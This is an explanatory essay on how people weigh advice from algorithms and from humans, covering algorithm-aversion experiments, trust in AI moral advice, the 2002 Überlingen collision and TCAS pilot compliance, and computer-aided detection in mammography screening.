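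People who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat them. Across the five experiments, the 741 people who saw both forecasters perform were among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of them saw it do better. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 for those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed with experience.

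The model in that experiment was not very accurate, however. It missed the true percentile by 23 points on average, while participants missed by 27. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who wrote "50" every time would have missed by about 25. People who watched the model learned that it was only slightly better than having no information, so they had good reason to lose confidence in it. They also had less to learn about their own forecasts, which they had rated lower to begin with. Betting on the worse forecaster was still a mistake, but it cost them only about 40 cents on average.

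Two further experiments used a much better model, which ranked US states by airline passengers with about half the participants' error. Dietvorst and colleagues found the effect again, but it was weaker. Their test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between having watched both forecasters and betting on the human one in the first experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in these two. The participants also differed, so the better model may not fully explain the weaker effect.

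A cleaner test has both advisers make the same mistake. In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017), Prahl and Van Swol had people forecast schedules for hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task. According to *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), a press release about the experiment, the advice came from either an "advanced computer system" or a person experienced in managing operating rooms, and it was bad on the seventh of 14 trials. Overall, people did not use the human's advice more than the computer's. But the paper's abstract reports that after the bad advice, their use of the computer's advice fell significantly more than their use of the human's.

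### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

One explanation for this harsher reaction is that people expect automation to be nearly perfect but know that humans err, so a single mistake is much stronger evidence against a machine. Suppose a user thinks a program has a 90% chance of working properly, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance of being broken, in which case it is right half the time. Overall, she expects it to be right about 94% of the time. A broken program is 50 times as likely to give a wrong answer as a working one, so after a single mistake she gives it only a 15% chance of working and expects it to be right about 57% of the time. For a human adviser judged on a record of 8 right answers out of 10, one mistake would lower the estimate by only 7 points, as in the earlier example.

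Her reaction would be reasonable given what she believes. If people really hold that belief, they should trust a machine more than a human expert before either has made a mistake, and take longer to forgive the machine after it makes one.

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested both predictions in an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least. They also thought the expert more reliable than the AI. Trust fell after the errors and recovered afterwards, and participants forgave all three advisers about equally.

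Other results count against the hypothesis. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model rated their confidence in it between 3.0 and 3.8 out of 5, some way short of expecting perfection. In a later study by Dijkstra (1999), mentioned by Logg and colleagues, people still preferred the expert system after seeing it err.

That leaves the operating-room result without a good explanation. Participants received one conspicuous piece of bad advice in a task they had never done, and perhaps a single failure seems more like a breakdown than scattered errors do. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. So far, people seem to react more harshly to a machine's errors than to a human's in some settings, but it is doubtful that they do so because they expect machines to be perfect.

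### Which person, and which machine

The order Rieger and colleagues found (expert, then AI, then novice) helps explain the conflicting results. In the experiments where Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation, the human advisers were mostly other participants, who had no special skill at guessing weights or predicting songs. People who prefer an algorithm to a stranger may still prefer a specialist to the algorithm. A doctor may well rank a colleague in infectious diseases above the dengue program and the program above a medical student.

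In *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019), participants chose a route for a military convoy with help from a person and an automated aid, each described as more or less expert. They tended to trust the person more, and favoured the machine only when its described expertise was far greater. Their trust also predicted whose advice they followed. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, summarise a similar proposal by Hou and Jung that covers many of the earlier findings. Hou and Jung propose that people accept a machine's advice in studies that present it as powerful and competent, and reject it in studies that present it as less competent than humans.

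People may also assume that human advisers have more expertise than machines. In Prahl and Van Swol's *Out with the humans, in with the machines* (2021), participants received forecasting advice from a person, a machine, or first one and then the other, and rated the human advisers as more expert and more useful.

But people do not always give more weight to advice labelled as human. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice from a GPT model on 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. Whether the students thought the advice came from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert" made no significant difference to the weight they gave it. They may have regarded a chatbot as an expert on questions of this kind. More worryingly, whether the advice was right also made no significant difference, which suggests that the students could not tell good advice from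 bad.

### What people think machines are good at

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) measured these beliefs directly. Across four of their experiments, 436 people judged paintings, photographs of cities, online comments or census records, and then saw advice labelled as human or AI. Both groups got the same advice and were told that its source was 80% accurate. The table shows which source most participants expected to do better, and how much the advice raised their accuracy.

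| Task | Expected to do better | Gain with human label, points | Gain with AI label, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the period of a painting | AI (67% of participants) | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Name the city in a photograph | AI (62%) | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Judge a person's income from census data | AI (66%) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Spot sarcasm in a comment | People (80%) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In the first three tasks, participants changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as AI. In the sarcasm task, they changed them more often when it was labelled as human. This did not make them more accurate, because the advice on sarcasm was wrong on more of the items. Among people who changed their answers, the label made little difference to how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore describe two steps, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and then how much to adjust. The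 label mainly affects the first step. They found much the same with dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

The label's effect is odd, because all the participants had heard the same accuracy figure. They may not have believed it, or may have thought that 80% accuracy overall was a poor guide to the item in front of them. Either way, publishing a program's accuracy may not be enough to overcome people's existing opinions of machines.

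Beliefs about a type of task can also change. *Trust in Algorithms* (2019), an article in NIM Marketing Intelligence Review, reports that people strongly preferred a human adviser for dating and only slightly preferred one for finance. Algorithms were less favoured for subjective tasks in general, but this difference disappeared among people who had read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. The preference for human dating advice may not contradict the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found for romantic attraction, because their participants were guessing what a third person would like and the human alternative was the average guess of 48 strangers.

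### When the alternative is one's own judgement

People's willingness to rely on a machine depends partly on whether the alternative is another person or themselves. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people who had not seen the model perform, using the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% let the model's estimate decide their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, but people had more confidence in themselves (2.9 out of 5) than in a stranger (2.5). As with the operators of the pasteurising plant, self-confidence mattered as well as trust. Some apparent algorithm aversion is therefore a preference for one's own opinion, which would count against a human adviser too.

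The same team asked 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them for the government, to estimate the man's weight and to forecast three events: Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as a person's. The professionals gave little weight to either, and they forecast less accurately than the public when the advice carried the algorithm label.

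The finding that professionals resist advice is well supported, but how much accuracy they lose by doing so is less certain. Accuracy was measured on only three events, and one of them, the cyber sanctions, happened even though the advice gave it a 12% chance. Anyone who ignored that advice was better off. Three events are too few to show that experts are generally less accurate when they trust themselves, particularly if they have information that the adviser lacks. The result does suggest that a test with members of the public is a poor guide to how specialists will treat a program.

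### Moral advice: less trust, similar influence

In recent experiments, researchers have turned to advice on moral and legal questions, which no laboratory result can settle. In many of these experiments, people follow the machine's advice even though they distrust it.

Aydin and Malle gave 196 people two legal dilemmas, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. Both had divided opinion almost evenly in a pretest. Participants rated their support for each decision from 0 to 100, read an argument attributed to a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated it again. The arguments shifted their ratings by 5 to 9 points on average, with no significant difference between the two advisers. But participants approved of the AI less than the human, by 10 points in the insanity case and by 8 in the parole case, though the parole difference fell just short of significance. Participants'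 approval of an adviser was unrelated to how far their ratings had shifted.

In a second experiment, 211 people heard opposing arguments from both advisers. The two were again about equally persuasive. Participants rated the human slightly higher for competence and reliability, and much higher for qualities such as sincerity and benevolence. Researchers using a trust questionnaire would therefore have found algorithm aversion that would not have shown up in a count of changed opinions.

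*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same split in a larger sample of 6,896 participants in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more, yet tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice. They shifted more when the AI gave deontological advice (based on duties and rules) than when it gave utilitarian advice (based on the best overall outcome). The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes 2025 research by Myers and Everett that may help explain this. People expected an AI to be more utilitarian than a human, and trusted it less when it was.

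People do not seem to follow the machine's reasons, either. *Justification optional* reports an experiment in which 1,269 people found moral advice no more acceptable with a justification than without one, whether they believed the adviser was a chatbot or a human moral adviser. This suggests that people who adopt moral advice may not have weighed the argument for it.

In 2026, Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's own publication, described a study from the school in which people rated advice without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues took 20 questions from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them in a similar style. The raters were 18 clergy and academics, 69 business students and 100 online participants. All three groups rated both Appiah's and GPT-4's answers highly, and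 the online participants preferred GPT-4's 59.6% of the time. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*.

The Wharton team then divided nearly 650 other people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemma and was asked whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer, and 72% did not want the AI. The second group read both answers, labelled by source, and 53% preferred the human's. The third group read both answers without labels, and 46% preferred the human's.

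Most of the aversion therefore disappeared once people had something to read. The effect of the label itself is the 7-percentage-point difference between the second and third groups. If the groups were equal in size and each person gave one answer, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so the label may have had no effect.

The experiment compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone over time, so it doesn't quite support Knowledge at Wharton's conclusion that the more people are exposed to AI's guidance, the more they trust it. It also measured which answer people found more useful. A reader can like a column's advice and follow it without ever finding out whether it was good, so even long experience with such an adviser would give her little of the feedback that let people in the warning-light experiment tell good advisers from bad ones.

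## The Überlingen collision: when a controller and a machine disagreed

Participants in the label experiments had little to lose by taking the wrong advice. Airline pilots sometimes have half a minute to choose between a human adviser and a machine, with everyone on board at risk. On 1 July 2002, over the German town of Überlingen, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while the collision-avoidance system in their cockpit advised them to climb. They descended and hit an aircraft whose crew was following its own system's advice to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

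### How TCAS finds a threat and divides the work

The BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, describes the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS, or ACAS in international standards) in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft and gets their height from the replies, their distance from the delay before each reply, and their bearing from a directional antenna. Every second, the computer uses these measurements to calculate how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest.

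At cruising height, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" when that time drops below 48 seconds. This traffic advisory means they should look out and be ready but not manoeuvre. If the time drops below 35 seconds and the aircraft are still likely to pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio, so if one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend".

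The designers assumed that a pilot would start the manoeuvre within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the remaining 30 seconds, an aircraft would climb or descend about 700 feet, allowing for the time it takes to reach that rate. If both crews comply, two aircraft that started at the same height would pass about 1,400 feet apart.

### The last fifty seconds

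A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles.

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. He was working at two screens with separate radio frequencies, and a late Airbus on the other frequency had taken up most of his attention. Technicians were also working on the equipment. The visual conflict warning was off, which he did not realise, and so were the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times but could not get through. He told the Tupolev to descend one minute after 21:33:49, the latest time at which that instruction would have kept the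 aircraft properly separated.

| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory; the copilot is away from his seat |
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic | The instructor in command orders a descent before the message ends | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the message | The descent begins just as TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend"; the captain starts down within about two seconds |
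| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | The instructor acknowledges it, and the descent steepens | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS issues "increase descent"; the captain complies |
| 21:35:13 | Reports the other aircraft on the right, although it is on the left | The instructor searches the wrong side | |
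| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's call | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS issues "increase climb"; the copilot points it out again | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller had turned back to the Airbus once he saw the Tupolev descending. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so he could see the Boeing's descent only eight seconds before the collision. The Tupolev copilot who questioned the descent had no official role on that flight, and the instructor outranked him.

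The controller's instruction and the TCAS advisory differed in more than their source, so the instructor's choice may not simply show trust in a person over a machine. The label experiments varied only the source. Here, the controller spoke first, gave a reason and repeated himself, and the crew had already begun to descend. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

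The controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed well below the Boeing. According to simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

### What the crews had learned

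The Boeing crew's operations manual prohibited manoeuvring against a resolution advisory. Pilots could disregard one only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that they need not change course. Both pilots on the crew had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, the captain as recently as the week before. But none of the exercises included an advisory that contradicted a controller.

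The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent about TCAS. One passage described looking out and carrying out the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional one. Another prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory, while a table listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The pilots had passed a course on TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, so the instructor had made only four flights abroad with it that year.

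International guidance didn't settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it did so in an annex that mostly contained technical specifications. In its operating procedures, it said that nothing in them should stop pilots from using their best judgement. The manufacturer called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control in its guide, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

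The BFU could not establish why the instructor followed the controller rather than TCAS. He may have expected controllers to be right, doubted that TCAS gave him authority to disobey one, or not known that the other crew would get the opposite advisory. If he did not know this, he lacked what Lee and See call process information. Knowing that the Boeing was probably about to descend would have helped him more than knowing how often TCAS was right.

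### A warning over Japan

Much the same thing had happened seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A climbing Japan Airlines Boeing 747 received an instruction to descend, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). TCAS then issued a climb advisory, but the captain kept descending, while the crew of a Japan Airlines DC-10 followed their own advisory to descend. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* adds that the controller mixed up the flight numbers and told flight 957, which did not exist in that airspace, to climb.

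The 747's captain thought he lacked the thrust to climb and might stall. He could see the DC-10 and dived beneath it, missing it by what he estimated was about 10 metres. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747. Jeziorski reported at the time that the two aircraft were carrying 676 people.

Fullbrook (2002) reported soon after Überlingen that the Japanese investigators wanted international rules to give TCAS's orders precedence over a controller's. The BFU recommended the same in October 2002, and ICAO has since accepted this. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written by a pilot, notes that American crews had followed TCAS over controllers all along.

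### Why a fixed rule can beat judgement

The doctor in the hundred dengue cases could do better than someone who followed the advice blindly if she recognised the patients she judged well. A pilot has much less information to judge by. Judging another aircraft's relative height by eye is almost impossible at night and at high altitude. An approaching aircraft also seems to grow very little until the last few seconds, when it is usually too late to avoid a collision.

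The more important difference is that the safety of a pilot's choice depends on what the other crew does. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, but they can't each choose a side for themselves. Two sensible crews weighing the same evidence may reach different conclusions, and at Überlingen one followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. A fixed rule lets each crew predict the other's manoeuvre without speaking to them.

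A rule that always favoured the controller would also be predictable, but it would rely on the part of the system that had probably just failed. A resolution advisory normally means the usual separation has broken down or is about to. The controller may not have noticed, may be using an old radar picture, or may be talking to only one of the crews. TCAS updates every second and coordinates both aircraft directly.

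Under such a rule, pilots have to rely on TCAS whether they trust it or not. American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond to an advisory effectively takes responsibility for safe separation.

### The captain who obeyed

The Boeing's captain descended, as the rule would later require, and this took him into the collision. He was on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller tell its crew to descend. A pilot free to use his judgement might have worked out that he should not descend as well. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer.

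TCAS also had a weakness. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would have made pilots distrust it. One condition was that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. At 21:35:24 the two were descending almost together, less than 100 feet apart, and TCAS issued no reversal. Engineers had developed a change to the logic before the accident. EUROCONTROL's simulations indicated that the change would have produced a reversal in time to avoid the collision, provided the Boeing's crew followed it.

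But the Boeing's captain could not have been sure that the Tupolev would keep descending. Its copilot was arguing for a climb. If the copilot had prevailed and the Boeing's captain had also decided to climb, the two aircraft could have collided at a higher altitude. The captain's judgement would have helped only if he had guessed correctly how an argument in another cockpit would end. He also had very little time to think, because his advisory came during the last second of the controller's message.

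Improving the logic is better than leaving each pilot to guess when it is wrong, though it can be slow. The American standards body approved the revised version in June 2008, six years after the collision, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*.

According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, pilots must follow an advisory unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as terrain or a stall. The BFU proposed that even a pilot who can't comply should never move in the opposite direction. That rule would have let the 747's captain level off if he feared a stall, but not keep descending.

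Seeing the other aircraft is a weaker reason to disregard a TCAS advisory than the older manuals suggested. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots' association IFALPA warns that the aircraft a pilot sees through the window may not be the one on the display. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no resolution advisories close to the ground.

### Testing without collisions

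If pilots must obey TCAS, someone else has to check that its advice is trustworthy. Engineers do this by simulating dangerous encounters. They can't wait for enough real collisions to count, for the same reasons that testing can't demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

They start with radar recordings of aircraft that came fairly close to each other. From these they build an encounter model, a statistical description of how often aircraft in such situations climb, turn, speed up or level off. A computer can draw millions of new encounters from the model, each with a probability that reflects real traffic. It runs every encounter twice, once without TCAS and once with TCAS and a simulated pilot who responds to the advisories. Because actual collisions are rare even in simulation, engineers usually count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally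 and 100 feet vertically. The result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it.

Suppose the encounters produce 1,000 near-collisions without TCAS. With it, 40 of these remain, and manoeuvres that TCAS advised cause 10 new ones. The risk ratio is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The 10 are worth reporting separately because a system that prevents many collisions can still cause a few. Überlingen is arguably one of those few, because the Boeing would have stayed level without its advisory.

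The ratio is practical because it can be calculated without knowing how often aircraft come dangerously close. But it depends on the mix of encounters and on how the simulated pilots behave. If they all respond correctly within five seconds, the simulation can't show what happens when a real crew does the opposite.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes simulations designed to stress the TCAS logic and expose its limits. It also says that the laboratory helped evaluate a 2004 proposal to change the reversal logic. That proposal came after monitoring of real flights in Europe showed engineers what happened when one aircraft did not follow its advisory.

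### What happens when some pilots don't comply

The table shows how much compliance matters when two aircraft are at the same height and each crew can follow its advisory, stay level, or go the opposite way. The risk ratios are invented, but the pattern follows from the geometry.

| | Other crew follows | Other crew stays level | Other crew goes the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crew follows** | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 |
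| **Crew stays level** | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Crew goes the opposite way** | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If 90% of crews follow their advisories, the rest stay level, and the two crews act independently, the overall ratio is

(0.9² × 0.05) + (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3) + (0.1² × 1) ≈ 0.10.

So the risk doubles when one crew in ten ignores its advisory. The next table gives the result for other mixtures.

| Follow | Stay level | Go the opposite way | Overall risk ratio |
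|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.24 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.33 |

Manoeuvring against the advisory is worse than doing nothing, because it cancels the benefit of the other crew's compliance. But a crew who know that others sometimes disobey should still comply, because with the 90%, 5% and 5% mixture, their ratio is 0.11 if they follow the advisory and about 0.34 if they stay level.

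### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow advisories much less often than the designers assumed. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski analysed radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of resolution advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, puts the share who flew the opposite way at 34%, based on 12 months of data over the core of Europe. The technical report *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) also concludes that pilots often do not fly advisories correctly.

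The 38% figure makes compliance look worse than it is in one respect, because the share of pilots following the advisory had risen markedly after 12 seconds, although almost a third were still not flying it correctly. A pilot who starts after 12 seconds instead of five loses about 175 feet of separation, but starting late is still much better than never starting.

The compliance rate also depends on how compliance is defined. The abstract of *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average. A brief lapse would keep a run from counting as full compliance but would barely lower the average.

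If a third of crews really went the opposite way and kept going, the case for obeying would be weak. With the invented ratios above and the European shares, a crew's own ratio would be about 0.45 if they complied and 0.48 if they stayed level. This overstates the problem, because real advisories often involve aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, but a coordination rule loses most of its value when many people break it. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 losses of separation in 2015 and put seven in the most severe class. In two of those, a crew had failed to follow an advisory, and only luck prevented a collision.

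*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* acknowledges that it did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Distrust is only one possible reason. Some pilots misunderstood the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Gaps in training are another likely cause. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained for advisories to cross the other aircraft's height only about 30% of the time.

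More automation may help. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly advisories through the autopilot or by following guidance on their displays. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic responses increased full compliance, but percentage compliance fell greatly for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Training was effective in their experiment, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

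### ACAS X

TCAS chooses its advice with rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they instead described how aircraft are likely to move and how pilots are likely to respond, and assigned a penalty to each bad outcome. The penalty is large for a near-collision and much smaller for an unnecessary alert or a reversal. An optimisation program then calculated the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a large table.

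Engineers ran ACAS X and TCAS through the same simulated encounters and compared how many near-collisions and alerts each produced. They also replayed recorded encounters from real traffic. When the results were unsatisfactory, they changed the penalties and recalculated the table. Adjusting the table this way carries the same risk as repairing a rule base with its own test cases. Flight tests, which began in 2013, could show that the equipment worked in real aircraft, but they involved far too few encounters to estimate a risk ratio.

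Two other kinds of test searched for failures directly. In one, a program looked for the most probable sequences of events that would end in a near-collision despite ACAS X, so engineers could study them. In the other, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proved mathematically which advice would keep two aircraft apart under stated assumptions about how they fly. They then compared their results with the table in a version of ACAS X under development and found situations where its advice conflicted with the proof. American and European standards bodies published standards for ACAS X in 2018.

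## Computer aids for reading mammograms: test results against clinical practice

Developers of the first computer aids for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) tested them on stored films from women whose cancers were found later, and estimated how much the advice would help radiologists. These estimates helped the programs win approval in the United States in 1998. Ten years later, radiologists were using them for most screening mammograms of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. But two large studies of routine practice found no clear benefit.

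### How the first program marked a film

Computer-aided detection (CAD) points out places on an image that a radiologist may have overlooked. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes the first approved system for mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker. A technician fed the film into a laser scanner, and the program searched the digital image for microcalcifications and masses. Microcalcifications are tiny bright specks, and the program put a triangle over them if three or more lay within about 2.5 mm of each other. Masses are larger bright patches, sometimes with spokes radiating from the centre, and the program marked them with an asterisk. Masses vary too much in shape for a fixed template, so the developers trained a neural network on hundreds of mammograms with known outcomes.

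The marks only showed the radiologist where to look, and she decided whether the place needed further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record states that the system was for use after the initial reading. A radiologist who followed this order would examine the film as usual, turn to the monitor, and then check the marked places on the film again. The marks could add to what she had found, but a missing mark was no reason to dismiss something she had already seen.

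### The evidence in 1998

The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers radiologists found by screening, they missed another 20. About half of the missed cancers had suspicious features that the radiologist overlooked, and the rest looked benign. The manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms indicated that ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The agency's advisory panel had endorsed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

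*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) examined 1,083 cancers found by screening at 13 facilities. For 427 of them, there was an earlier screening mammogram on which nobody had detected the cancer. Panels of radiologists reviewed these earlier films blind and judged that 115 of the women should have been called back for more tests. The computer-aided detection program marked the right place in 89 of those 115 cases, or 77%.

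The study also recorded how often 14 radiologists recalled women before and after they got the program. The rate fell from 8.3% to 7.6%, which was not a significant change. Burhenne concluded that CAD could have prevented 77% of the misses without increasing recalls.

But the 77% is based on the program's marks on old films, whereas the recall rates reflect radiologists' decisions about new ones. A radiologist can find an extra cancer only by recalling a woman she would otherwise have sent home. If recalls did not rise, radiologists may have been dismissing nearly all the marks, including some correct ones.

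The FDA may have derived its figure similarly. If radiologists overlook 10 cancers in 100 and the program marks 77% of them, acting on every correct mark would raise detection from 80 to 87.7. The announcement does not include the calculation, so the match could be a coincidence.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three measures describe how well a radiologist, with or without a program, separates women with cancer from women without it. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls for further tests. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

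Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 50 of them have breast cancer. The radiologist's sensitivity is 84% and her specificity is 90%.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 42 | 995 | 1,037 |
| Not recalled | 8 | 8,955 | 8,963 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 42/1,037, or about 4%. So about 24 of every 25 recalled women do not have cancer, although the radiologist judges 90% of healthy women correctly. This happens because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 199 to 1.

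Now suppose a program raises her sensitivity by four points, to 88%, and lowers her specificity by three points, to 87%. She finds two more cancers but recalls about 300 more healthy women, because the loss in specificity applies to women without cancer, a far larger group than those with it.

Positive predictive value depends directly on how common the disease is, unlike sensitivity and specificity. If the same radiologist read a test set with 100 cancers and 100 normal films, she would recall 84 women with cancer and 10 without, so her positive predictive value would be 89%.

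### What happened in clinics

Radiologists adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) quickly after Medicare began paying more for mammograms read with it in 2002. They had used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

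In 2007 the New England Journal of Medicine published a study of CAD in routine practice. It covered 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. The researchers linked the mammograms to cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven facilities introduced CAD during the period, so the researchers could compare their results before and after the change, and with those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

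Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, taken between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. The first two columns of figures below come from the seven facilities in the 2007 study, and the other two from Lehman and colleagues.

| | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
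|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the 2007 study, the fall in specificity was far too large to be due to chance. Biopsies rose by about 20%, and the researchers estimated that using CAD meant recalling 157 more women, 15 of whom would have a biopsy, for each extra cancer found. The rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Only 156 women with cancer were screened with CAD, so its true sensitivity could have been between 77% and 89%. The researchers calculated that they would need about 750,000 mammograms for a firm answer.

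The mix of cancers the facilities found also changed after they adopted CAD, with ductal carcinoma in situ rising from 28% to 37% of the total. In this condition, abnormal cells are confined to a milk duct. It generally progresses more slowly than invasive cancer, if at all. The program was good at marking calcifications, which often accompany it. Finding it early may save some lives but may also lead to unnecessary treatment.

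By the second study, digital images had replaced film and radiologists had more practice with CAD. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement even when they left out each radiologist's first year with the program. CAD no longer reduced specificity, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of the marks.

Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. If cancer was as common among their patients as in the whole study, their readings without CAD included about 230 cancers, and a six-point difference amounts to about 15 of them. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup and the radiologists did not choose at random where to use CAD. The difference still raises the possibility that CAD made some radiologists miss cancers.

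### Why the test results did not carry over

CAD's results are disappointing mostly because cancer is rare at screening. The most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues could find is that CAD raises detection by 20%, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The program would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each useful one. A radiologist who correctly dismissed 99% of the false marks would still act on 20 to 40 of them.

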